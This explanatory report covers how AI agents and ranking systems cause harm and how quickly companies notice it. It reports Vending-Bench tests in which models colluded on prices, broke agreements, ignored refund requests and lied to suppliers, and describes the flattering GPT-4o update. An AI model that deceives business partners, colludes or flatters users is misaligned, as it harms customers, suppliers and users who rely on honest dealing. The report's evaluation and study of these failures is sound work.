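Running a shop involves many decisions besides setting prices, and some of them offer chances to cheat. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. TechFeed reports that the model starts with $500 and is scored only on its final bank balance. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

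The models' instructions were to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance. The models often recognised that they were in a simulation, and nobody was harmed.

Unlike the pricing programs, these models could make explicit agreements. According to Inc., Claude Opus 4.6 asked its competitors to charge $2.50 for snacks and soft drinks and $3.00 for water, telling one of them, "It benefits us all". In a contest in July 2026, when all the models were paying $1.50 a bottle, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026).

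Suppose three sellers split 300 customers evenly at $2.15 a bottle. Each makes 65 cents a bottle, or $65 in total. If one drops its price to $2.14 and every customer picks the cheapest machine, it makes $192 and the others make nothing. A seller therefore gains the most from a price agreement by breaking it before the others respond.

Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces in the July contest, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and dividing up products. If companies' agents did this in a real market, their emails would give prosecutors evidence of an agreement, which they lack when programs only react to each other's prices.

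The models also saved money at customers' expense. Over six runs, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and carried no clear penalty. This was correct within the test, which scored only the balance, but a real owner would also care about complaints and lost customers.

Withholding refunds didn't win the contest. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000. Its refunds came to about $109 a run, or 1.5% of its final balance. (A report in the trade publication Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), gives Opus 5 the highest balance, $11,182, but TechFeed attributes that figure to the test in which each model runs a machine alone.)

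The models also made false claims to suppliers. Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer, ordering more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, and got a 40% discount. According to Claude World, it had been buying from the supplier's competitors and placed only one more order. Opus 5 invented quotes from other suppliers.

Some newer models behaved better than their predecessors and others behaved worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, published in May 2026, reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models and that the company found no deception in its runs. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, published in June, reports that such behavior returned with Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price and planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer. Fable 5 was the only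 model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

Opus 4.8 also earned much less than its predecessors, but it lost money by paying fraudulent suppliers, a mistake unrelated to honesty. Sol won in July while paying refunds, so Opus 4.8's lower earnings are not good evidence that honesty reduces profit.

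It is debatable how far these results apply to real shops. A model that recognises a simulation may treat it as a game in which bluffing is allowed, and could reasonably interpret "whatever it takes" as permission. But nobody told the models to lie to suppliers or form cartels, and a hurried shop owner might well write a similar instruction. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, told Sky News, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), that people are less likely to encounter such behaviour in released models because companies train them further first.

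Unlike a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error which ad to show, these models also didn't learn to cheat during the test. They inferred from the goal that giving a false quote or ignoring a refund request would serve it. A model may use such an exploit on its first day, so a company can't rely on seeing it emerge gradually in the data. But the model's reasoning and emails are in plain language, so a person who reads them can often see what it is doing, which nobody could do with a table of Q-values.

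### Real shops

Agents have run a few real shops, where the main problem has been losing money. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and told it to make a profit. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the trial as close to success but with some curious failures. Another agent ran a kiosk in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* and lost its money, according to Futurism. Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of physical retail. One, called Mona, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and accepted a loss on an event in return for publicity, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence.

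People have supervised these shops far more closely than an ad auction. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company's network of vending machines was still small enough for staff to check almost every customer interaction by hand, and that they looked for deception and for scams on customers. The lack of reported fraud is therefore encouraging, but it comes from only a handful of closely supervised shops.

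### Discounts the advertiser had switched off

In November 2026, Meta's ad tools displayed a shop's discounts in an ad even though promotions were off in the ad the advertiser had copied. A report of the incident traced the discounts to a separate setting, which may have been on by default. If so, people at Meta chose the behaviour when they designed the tool, and the software did not learn it. Software could plausibly learn to show discounts, because they attract clicks and the shop bears the cost. Meta could find out which happened by checking whether the discounts appeared in every ad with that setting on or mainly in ads where they raised the click rate.

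## How long it took to notice, and who noticed

An advertiser who finds an unwanted discount in an ad can complain the same day. A driver who pays three cents too much for a litre of petrol has no way of telling. Four dates make it possible to compare how such different problems came to light:

- Onset is when the harmful behaviour began.
- The first internal warning is when someone at the company first raised the problem.
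- Outside discovery is when someone outside the company first recognised it.
- Correction is when the company stopped the behaviour.

The detection lag is the time from onset until someone able to act recognised the problem. It can be longer than the time from onset to the first warning, because an employee who gives a warning may have no power to act on it. A warning can also come before onset, if someone objects to a change the company hasn't launched yet.

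### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate each response. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update that month added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

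The new signal was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI does not say how it weighted the signals, but invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

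| Weight of user feedback | Reward for the honest answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher once user feedback has more than a third of the weight. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight to user feedback would seem harmless when tested separately, but together they would reward flattery.

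Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. Some of the experts who try out each new model by hand said that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable evaluations and A/B tests and launched it.

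*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes the same decision. Four employees told the reporters that users in the A/B test preferred the update, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The return rate had become an important measure for the product team. If users came back because the update flattered them, this fault would have improved its test results.

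The two accounts differ on what the testers warned about. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, apparently before the launch. If the employees are right, the first internal warning was specifically about sycophancy.

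OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

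The previous version, GG, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. But GG was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding, so OpenAI kept it. The company didn't release a less validating default model until August.

Earlier signs had appeared in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These reports can't show how many of the crises flattery caused, because some people would have fallen ill anyway. OpenAI recognised the extreme version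 of the problem in about three days but took much longer to deal with the milder one.

### Bad search results that looked like success

A fault in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Microsoft judged Bing's progress by its share of all searches and by its revenue, so the fault appeared to help on both counts.

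Users who didn't find what they wanted searched again. They also clicked on more ads, which had become more relevant compared with the results beside them. Kohavi and colleagues split the number of searches into three parts to show what went wrong:

searches per month = users × sessions per user × searches per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 users each have ten sessions a month with two searches per session, for a total of 20,000 searches. If poor results raise searches per session to 2.4 and cut sessions per user to 9.5, the total rises 14% to 22,800, even though people are coming back less often. The researchers recommend sessions per user as the main measure to increase, because satisfied users return.

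Kohavi and colleagues don't say when the fault occurred or how quickly staff found it, though each of the five puzzles in their paper took weeks or months to explain. Anyone looking at the results page could have seen that something was wrong, but a smaller decline in quality would have been harder to spot.

*Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, by Song, Shi and Fu (2013), gives an idea of how hard it can be to notice the harm from worse search results. In early 2011, the Microsoft researchers gave a random half of 2.2 million people an older, worse ranking method for 47 days. Sessions per user rose for the first three days and then declined, and the decline took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. A company that ended the test on day three would have seen more visits and more searches. Over the whole experiment, people with the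 worse results used the search engine on an average of 4.500 days, compared with 4.515 for the others.

The researchers also measured how often searches succeeded, counting a search as successful if the user clicked a result and stayed there for more than 30 seconds. This success rate fell as soon as the ranking got worse, so the two-week delay came partly from the choice of measure.

Waiting for users to leave also reveals a problem only if they have somewhere to go. According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, the court that found Google had a search monopoly cited an internal study showing that Google could make its search worse without losing revenue. Ryan Moulton, an engineer who has worked on Google's rankings for over 18 years, disputes how courts have read the company's experiments. In posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable, he says people attempt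 fewer tasks when results get worse. He also says he never learned how the experiments he set up affected ad revenue, because Google keeps that information from its search staff. The Bing fault suggests that Moulton and the court could both be right, since people who find less in the results may click on more ads.

### A safeguard that worked backwards

Facebook moves some posts down the feed instead of deleting them, such as posts from accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation. In October 2021, its engineers noticed a surge of misinformation. The feed was promoting posts from these accounts instead of demoting them, increasing their views by as much as 30%, according to an internal report obtained by The Verge and described in Heath's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content*. The feed also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

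The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge died down after a few weeks, then came back several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The fault had been in the code since 2019 but had no noticeable effect until the surge in October 2021. It therefore went undetected for more than a year and a half, although the engineers noticed the harm very soon after it began. They then took about five months to repair it. This was a programming error in a safeguard rather than an exploit that software had found, but the feed's ordinary measures of success showed no sign of it.

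According to the internal report, the failure had exposed up to half of all feed views to possible harm. Meta told Protocol that The Verge had "vastly overstated" the problem and that it affected only a very small number of views (*Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug*, 2022). Both claims could be true if half of all views passed through the faulty ranking but few of them contained a post that Facebook wanted to demote. Outsiders couldn't check because Meta had closed CrowdTangle, the main tool for tracking popular posts, to new users.

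The public learned of the failure on 31 March, nearly three weeks after it was fixed. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's civic integrity team, asked "How would we even know?" about such accidents.

### Twelve cases

The table lists these three cases with nine others, roughly in order of how long they took to be discovered. Many dates are unknown, often because companies rarely publish when their staff first raised a problem.

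| Case | Onset | First internal warning | Outside discovery | Correction | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent videos on Instagram | About 25 Feb 2025 | Unknown | 25 Feb 2025 | By 26 Feb 2025 | Users, as far as is known |
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 Apr 2025 | Before launch | About 25 Apr 2025 | 28–29 Apr 2025 | Expert testers |
| $24 million book on Amazon | Unknown | None known | 2011 | 2011 | Customers |
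| Poor results on Bing | Unknown, by 2012 | Unknown | 2012, when staff published it | Unknown | Staff, in an experiment |
| Pop-up ads on Amazon | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Some months after onset | Staff, from long-run data |
| Facebook's ranking failure | 2019 (code), Oct 2021 (harm) | Oct 2021 | 31 Mar 2022 | 11 Mar 2022 | Engineers |
| eBay's ads on its own name | Unknown | By Mar 2012 | By Mar 2013 | Unknown | Staff, in an experiment |
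| German petrol margins | 2017–18 | Unknown | By 2020 | None known | Academics |
| Facebook's 2018 ranking change | 2018 | Late 2017 | Autumn 2018 | Partial, by Oct 2021 | An employee |
| Skewed job ads on Facebook | Unknown | Unknown | By 2019 | Partial, by 2025 | Academics |
| RealPage's rent software | Unknown | Unknown | By 2024, in lawsuits | Settlement proposed Nov 2025 | Unknown |
| Scam ads on Meta | Unknown | By 2022 | By 2023 | Incomplete in Dec 2026 | Unknown |

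Staff were the first known to notice in half of these cases. They have the data, but the sample also favors them, since several of the cases are public only because staff wrote about them.

### Why some problems surface in days

One person can recognise some problems from a single example, such as a book priced at $24 million or a feed consisting of killings, without a control group.

Other problems show up only in a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Pricing software added 3.2 cents a litre at some German petrol stations, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. Petrol prices change all the time, so a driver can't know what the price would have been without the software. eBay couldn't tell which buyers would have come without its ads until it stopped running some of the ads in a trial, which Slate (2013) dates to March 2012.

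Small effects also take far more data to detect. A test needs about a hundred times as many people to detect an effect one-tenth as large.

A system's main measure can also hide a harm. Greg Linden (2012) recalls that pop-up ads won A/B tests at Amazon because they raised revenue in the very short term. The ads stayed up for months, until staff could show that they were hurting customers' long-term happiness and the company's revenue.

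The twelve cases differ in many other ways, so they can't establish that visibility explains the difference. Comparing a strong and a weak version of the same harm is fairer, and GPT-4o and Instagram each provide such a pair. On Tuesday 25 February 2025, many Instagram users reported a stream of videos of people being beaten or killed, according to Duffy's *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels*. Meta said the next day that it had fixed the error, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta Apologizes for Surge of Graphic Content on Instagram Reels* (2025).

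But CBS News interviewed users who had seen unwanted violent videos before and after that day. Between February and April 2025, it identified more than 600 accounts that posted real violence. Instagram recommended more than 300 accounts even though it had already flagged posts on them as sensitive. Meta says its policy is not to recommend violent content. In both pairs, the company dealt with the extreme version within days but left the milder one in place for months.

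Even a thinly spread harm can come to light quickly if someone measures it separately. No user could have noticed that Facebook's ranking failure was giving misinformation up to 30% more views, but engineers saw the surge when it began. Meta's spokesman said that the ranking inconsistencies coincided with small rises in internal metrics, so the company was apparently already measuring what went wrong.

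Scam ads break the pattern in the opposite direction. Rhode Island's lawsuit against Meta includes an ad that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days. Meta's own ad library contained more than 2,000 versions of it, according to *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026). The ad is about as visibly absurd as a $24 million book, but making a problem easy to notice doesn't ensure that anyone will act on it.

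### Knowing and not acting

Until economists studied the data, drivers in Germany had no way of knowing that software had raised petrol margins, so nobody could have stopped it. Facebook's engineers knew in October 2021 that something was wrong but couldn't find the cause. In other cases, staff understood the problem but the company didn't fix it.

*Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, Gulf Times' reprint of a Reuters report on Meta's scam ads, describes an employee who in 2025 began issuing a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser that had drawn the most complaints about scams. Reuters checked five of the accounts named in one report and found that two were still live more than six months later. Meta's managers had also set targets for reducing the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027,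 down from a 2024 estimate of 10.1% that Meta disputes. Meta had therefore detected the problem and decided how much of it to accept for the time being.

Lawsuits followed in spring 2026, when consumer groups and local prosecutors began suing Meta over scam ads. On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue. It is asking the court to penalise conduct that staff had already recorded, and its complaint relies partly on the documents that Reuters had described almost a year earlier.

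Facebook's 2018 ranking change drew its first warning before it took effect. In late 2017, an employee asked whether giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a like would favour controversial posts, according to a news report carried by Canal Meio. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in autumn 2018 that the most divisive material was going viral, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Slashdot. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that Facebook data scientists cited his complaint in a memo about the change's "unhealthy side effects". Mark Zuckerberg resisted some proposed fixes because he feared they would reduce engagement, according to the Journal's text in the AI Incident Database.

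When Facebook stopped counting the angry reaction in its rankings, users saw less misinformation and were as active as before, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

OpenAI's decision to launch its update is harder to judge. The testers were right, and OpenAI now says it should have listened. But companies don't publish the warnings that turn out to be wrong. Overruling the testers was a serious mistake if they seldom object, but an ordinary decision that went badly if they feel uneasy about most updates and most turn out well. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't say how its testers felt about the others.

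### Cases that nobody has found

The table leaves out problems that nobody has discovered yet, which makes the average lag look shorter than it is. Suppose that 20 problems begin every January, ten that take a month to find and ten that take eight years. By the end of the tenth year, people have found all 100 of the quick ones but only the 20 slow ones that began in the first two years. The lags on record average 1.4 years, while the average for all 200 problems is about four.

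For the same reason, the table understates the typical lag. It also omits many faults that companies repaired within hours and never announced, which makes the typical lag look longer. But faults that last a few hours usually do little damage, so the typical lag for the problems that matter most is probably longer than the table suggests.

The table also cannot show how often these systems go wrong. Twelve known failures at several companies over about 15 years are very few compared with the 10,000 or more experiments that one large platform can run each year, but nobody knows how many other changes caused unmeasured harm.

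Even in the known cases, discovery often depended on unusual access to information. Reuters had Meta's internal documents, and eBay let its economists publish results that reflected badly on its own marketing. Researchers could study German petrol stations because the law requires stations to report every price change. Without such a law, the same pricing software could raise margins by the same amount, and economists would not have the data to detect it.

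## Which checks worked and what they cost

A platform can study its own users without a reporting law like Germany's for petrol prices, because it can choose at random which users get a change. Outsiders can't do this, so they rely on test accounts, leaked documents and courts.

### Standing holdouts

An A/B test usually compares one change with no change for a few weeks. A standing holdout keeps a randomly chosen group away from many changes, or from ads altogether, for months or years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* explains that Facebook runs thousands of tests a day and uses a holdout group to measure their combined effect over the longer term. Collis also used that group as a nine-year experiment on how ads affect users. Lift tests similarly measure the effect of a single ad campaign.

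Small harms add up. If 20 launches each reduce visits by 0.2%, ordinary tests could easily miss every one, but a holdout group that received none of the launches would end up visiting about 4% more often than everyone else.

Holdouts are expensive. A platform that earns $10 billion a year from ads and shows none to 0.5% of its users gives up about $50 million. Results come slowly and don't show which of the 20 launches caused the harm. On a social network, a holdout also misses harm that spreads between users. For example, if a new ranking makes people write ruder posts, the holdout group reads those posts too.

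### How Google measured ad blindness

Showing more ads brings in more clicks at first, but people may learn to ignore them. Suppose a search page has two ads and users click on 3% of the ads they see, which makes six clicks per 100 pages. Adding a third, less relevant ad lowers the average click rate to 2.5% but raises the total to 7.5 clicks, so a one-week test would show a 25% gain. If people then become 25% less willing to click, the three ads bring in only 5.6 clicks per 100 pages, fewer than the original six. The extra ad increases total clicks only if willingness to click falls by less than 20%.

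Google's search ads team found this slow change very hard to measure while the two groups were seeing different ads, because seasons and updates to the ad system also altered the gap between the groups, often by more than the effect itself. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe a simple solution in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. After months of showing the groups different ads, Google shows both the same ads. Any difference in how often they click must then come from what they saw before.

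This method gives no answer until the treatment ends, so the team added a second experiment. In the example, Google would pick a new random set of people each day from those who normally see two ads, and show them three for that day only. It would compare them with people who have been seeing three ads for weeks. Both groups see three ads that day, so the difference between them shows how much the weeks of exposure have changed people.

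*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the ads people have seen or clicked affects how willing they are to click ads later. Good ads make them more willing, so showing more ads doesn't always cause ad blindness. The team built a model that predicts this long-run effect from measures available in a short test. In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which the team says was good for both users and the business.

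This is unusually good evidence that a check changed what a company did, although it comes from Google's own staff. The check was slow because each study took about three months and gave the model only one data point. The model also couldn't easily predict the effects of changes to the page's design, and an experiment that randomises users doesn't show how advertisers will react.

The method also depended on measuring the right response. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) hid 82% of the ads that a group of Facebook users would have seen, and the time those users spent on Facebook rose by only 6%. A company that judged its ads by time on the site would see little reason to show fewer, even if people had stopped looking at the ads. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) studied how members' behaviour changed over time when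 they were shown different numbers of ads, because revenue and engagement often conflict there.

### Choosing a proxy from past tests

Netflix runs thousands of tests a year and can't wait months for each one, so it decides which changes to launch using a rule based on measures available sooner. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) used 123 finished Netflix tests to estimate how much each of several rules would have raised the company's main measure of success.

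A direct calculation would give the wrong answer because winning options win partly by chance. Suppose a new row of films has no effect, but the group that sees it happens to contain more keen viewers, who watch more and are less likely to cancel. A rule based on viewing time picks the new row, and the same data show fewer cancellations, so viewing time wrongly looks like an excellent guide to retention.

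Chou and colleagues split the participants in each test at random, used most of them to pick a winner, and measured the winner's success among the rest. A chance surplus of keen viewers in the first group doesn't carry over to the second.

The best rule would have raised the total gain from the 123 tests by an estimated 33%. That percentage refers to the size of the improvement, not the number of subscribers. Under this rule, Netflix launches the version with the largest gain on a new proxy if its gain on either the new or old proxy is statistically significant. Netflix adopted the rule and had calculated the new proxy for 257 tests by February 2025.

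The estimate is uncertain. If the new rule were no better than the old one, chance would produce a difference at least this large 7% to 9% of the time. The team also tried other rules that it didn't report, and choosing the best of several estimates again favours one that looks good partly by chance. But the check was cheap because Netflix already had the data, and the new rule cost little to introduce.

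Amazon has tested how much the weights within a proxy matter. In *Design and Evaluation of Whole-Page Experience Optimization for E-commerce Search*, Lahiri, Jumde and colleagues (2026) scored search pages by how well the products matched the brand a shopper had typed. One version of the score weighted the top, middle and bottom of the page by where people click (60%, 25% and 15%). The other used estimates of how much a match in each place adds to a customer's spending over 12 weeks (63%, 37% and 0%).

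In a month-long test, both versions raised short-term revenue and clicks. Long-term revenue fell by 0.001% with the click-based weights and rose by 0.005% with the other weights. These differences are tiny, but Lahiri and colleagues report that they are statistically significant. The short-term results did not indicate that one version would do worse later.

### Asking users

A platform can also ask people whether they liked what they saw. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou does this. On about 0.5% of views, Kuaishou shows a small box under the video with the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" Users can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. Fewer than 2% respond, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer.

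Users' answers about whether a video satisfied them are so few that they would make almost no difference to a model that also learns from billions of clicks. Kuaishou therefore trains a separate part of the model on the answers alone. It then trains the main model to rank videos that users called satisfying above those they didn't.

In Kuaishou's seven-day test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and dissatisfied ones fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Viewing time also rose by about half a per cent in each, so the company didn't have to give up engagement to get better answers. The questions interrupted users on about one view in 200.

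It is less clear that users were better off. Kuaishou trained the system on a questionnaire and then used the same questionnaire to judge it. The questionnaire appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so people who dislike a video and leave before then never get to answer. Kuaishou checked the answers by showing that users who said they were satisfied also watched and liked the videos more. This agreement is reassuring, but it can't show that the answers measure anything that viewing and likes don't.

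Surveys also leave out people other than the user. For example, re-sorting Twitter feeds by what users said they wanted hardly reduced the attacks in those feeds on the users' political opponents.

### Guardrails and limits on a proxy's use

A guardrail metric is a second measure that must not get worse if a change is to be launched. Chou and colleagues give app crashes and contacts with customer service as examples. A launch rule with a guardrail might say:

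launch if viewing time rises significantly **and** the test rules out a rise of more than 1% in customer service contacts

A weaker version blocks a launch only if the rise in contacts is statistically significant. Suppose a test finds that contacts rose by 2%, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. The weaker rule allows the change because the rise could be due to chance. The stricter rule blocks it because the true rise could be as large as 5%. But the stricter rule needs much more data, since cutting the margin of error from 3 points to 1 takes nine times as many users.

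A guardrail can also detect harm too late. When Microsoft deliberately gave people worse search results in 2011, visits took almost two weeks to show a significant decline. The worse results would have passed a one-week test under the weaker rule.

Adding guardrails catches more kinds of harm but also blocks more good changes. If each of 20 independent guardrails raises a false alarm for 2.5% of harmless changes, about 40% of harmless changes will set off at least one.

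Guardrails don't work for harms that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI, for example, had no launch test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

Another safeguard is to limit what a proxy may decide. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy that Meta uses for a chatbot. Each live experiment takes seven days, and Meta can run only a few of those its engineers would like. Software therefore uses new versions' responses to 4,832 fixed examples to predict which versions would raise engagement. Meta uses these predictions to choose which versions to test on real users, then uses the results of those tests to decide which to launch.

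The software first estimates how likely each response is to bring the user back with a new request within six hours. It then uses past experiments to convert the average estimate into a predicted change in engagement. In 113 later comparisons, the converted score never predicted a significant change in the wrong direction, while the unconverted score did so 31 times. On a measure that counts both false alarms and missed effects against the score, the converted score got 81.1% and the unconverted one 34.3%. The converted score's predictions were less reliable when the two versions being compared were about equally capable.

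This limit protects Meta if its forecast is wrong, but it doesn't help if engagement is a bad target, because the live tests also measure engagement. People may return because an answer was useful, because it was wrong, or because the chatbot flattered them. If engineers test only the highest-scoring of many versions, every version that reaches users has already been selected for bringing people back, and a live test that rewards the same thing is unlikely to reveal the harm.

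### The housing-ad settlement

Academic audits showed that Facebook delivered job and housing ads unevenly by sex and race, but the researchers could not make Meta change this. The US government sued Meta over its housing ads on 21 June 2022, and a court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Fair Housing Act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's summary of the case. It also had to build a Variance Reduction System that changes who sees housing ads.

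The system compares two sets of shares. One is each group's share of all the ads shown to the eligible audience, the people who fit the advertiser's targeting, over the past 30 days. The other is its share of the showings of this particular ad. The settlement defines variance, which here differs from the usual statistical term, as

variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible share − actual share|

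Suppose the eligible shares are 57% white, 10% Black, 18% Hispanic and 15% other, and the actual shares are 45%, 25%, 17% and 13%. The differences are 12, 15, 1 and 2 points, and the variance is half their sum, or 15%. Meta would have to move 15% of the showings from one group to another to make the shares match. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from their surnames and postcodes.

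When the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids. In the earlier example, a bakery's job ad was worth 1.8 cents when shown to Ben and lost to a clothing ad worth 2 cents. Multiplying the bakery's bid by 1.2 would raise the value to 2.16 cents, and Ben would see the job ad. The part of the system that adjusts bids receives the ad's latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not any individual's race or sex.

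The requirements became stricter in stages until the end of 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* says they cover the "vast majority" of housing ads, with court oversight until 27 June 2026. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, verified the results. The table shows the share of housing ads with at least 300 showings that fell within each limit. It combines figures from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and a later report by the firm.

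| Limit on variance | Final requirement | May–August 2023 | Later report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 93.5% | 93.8% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 86.7% | 83.8% |
| Race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| Race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 57.6% | 58.8% |

Meta met every requirement, and Guidehouse confirmed that it still did between May and August 2024. But the final rules allowed about one housing ad in five to have a racial variance above 10%.

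In mid-2023, the share of ads within the 10% race limit exactly matched the final requirement, months before it took effect. That share later rose by only about one percentage point, while the share within the 5% sex limit fell by three points but stayed well above its requirement. Meta may have built the system only to meet the requirements, which would explain these results. But the negotiators may also have based the requirements on what the system could achieve, and estimating race is harder than recording sex.

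Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly because Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on invented data. In one test, 43.6% of ads were within the 5% race limit when measured with Meta's samples, compared with 39.2% in the full data. Guidehouse judged the sample size reasonable, but this 4.4-point error is larger than the two points by which Meta later exceeded the required share of ads within that limit. The error on real ads may be different.

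### Meeting the requirement without helping anyone

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* tested the system from outside by running the same ads with and without it. The ads were for things like golf and hair products, and the researchers switched the system on by labelling them as housing ads. In all 18 pairs used to measure race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

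The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that used the system. This makes those ads look closer to the baseline than they may have been. The drop in variance is large enough that the system probably worked by the settlement's measure, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

The ads that used the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less. Dividing an audience more fairly can therefore leave everyone with fewer opportunities if the audience also shrinks.

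The settlement's measure allows other bad outcomes. It counts showings rather than people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly equal. It also gives every ad the same weight, however many people see it. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of the showings. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the 10% race requirement while leaving most showings unchanged. The researchers have no evidence that Meta did this. They recommend counting people and setting separate requirements for large and small ads. Upturn (2025) turned the study into a guide for lawyers and enforcement agencies.

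Meta also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) had called the first independent review another step towards fairness. The hair-product ad reached an audience that was 43% to 44% Black when labelled as housing, 55% to 60% when labelled as a job or credit ad, and 60% to 65% with no label. These results come from one ad shown to three audiences, but they suggest that the system had much less effect where no court required it.

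The extra cost was avoidable. The researchers also split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, the four campaigns reached more people in each group than Meta's system did with the same $20. Most advertisers don't know the race of their audience, but Meta already estimates it and could split advertisers' budgets for them.

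### Leaks, lawsuits and regulators

An audit can show what an ad system does, but a leak can show what managers knew about it, as the leaked internal documents on Meta's scam ads did. Leaks are hard to plan for because they depend on someone inside the company taking a personal risk.

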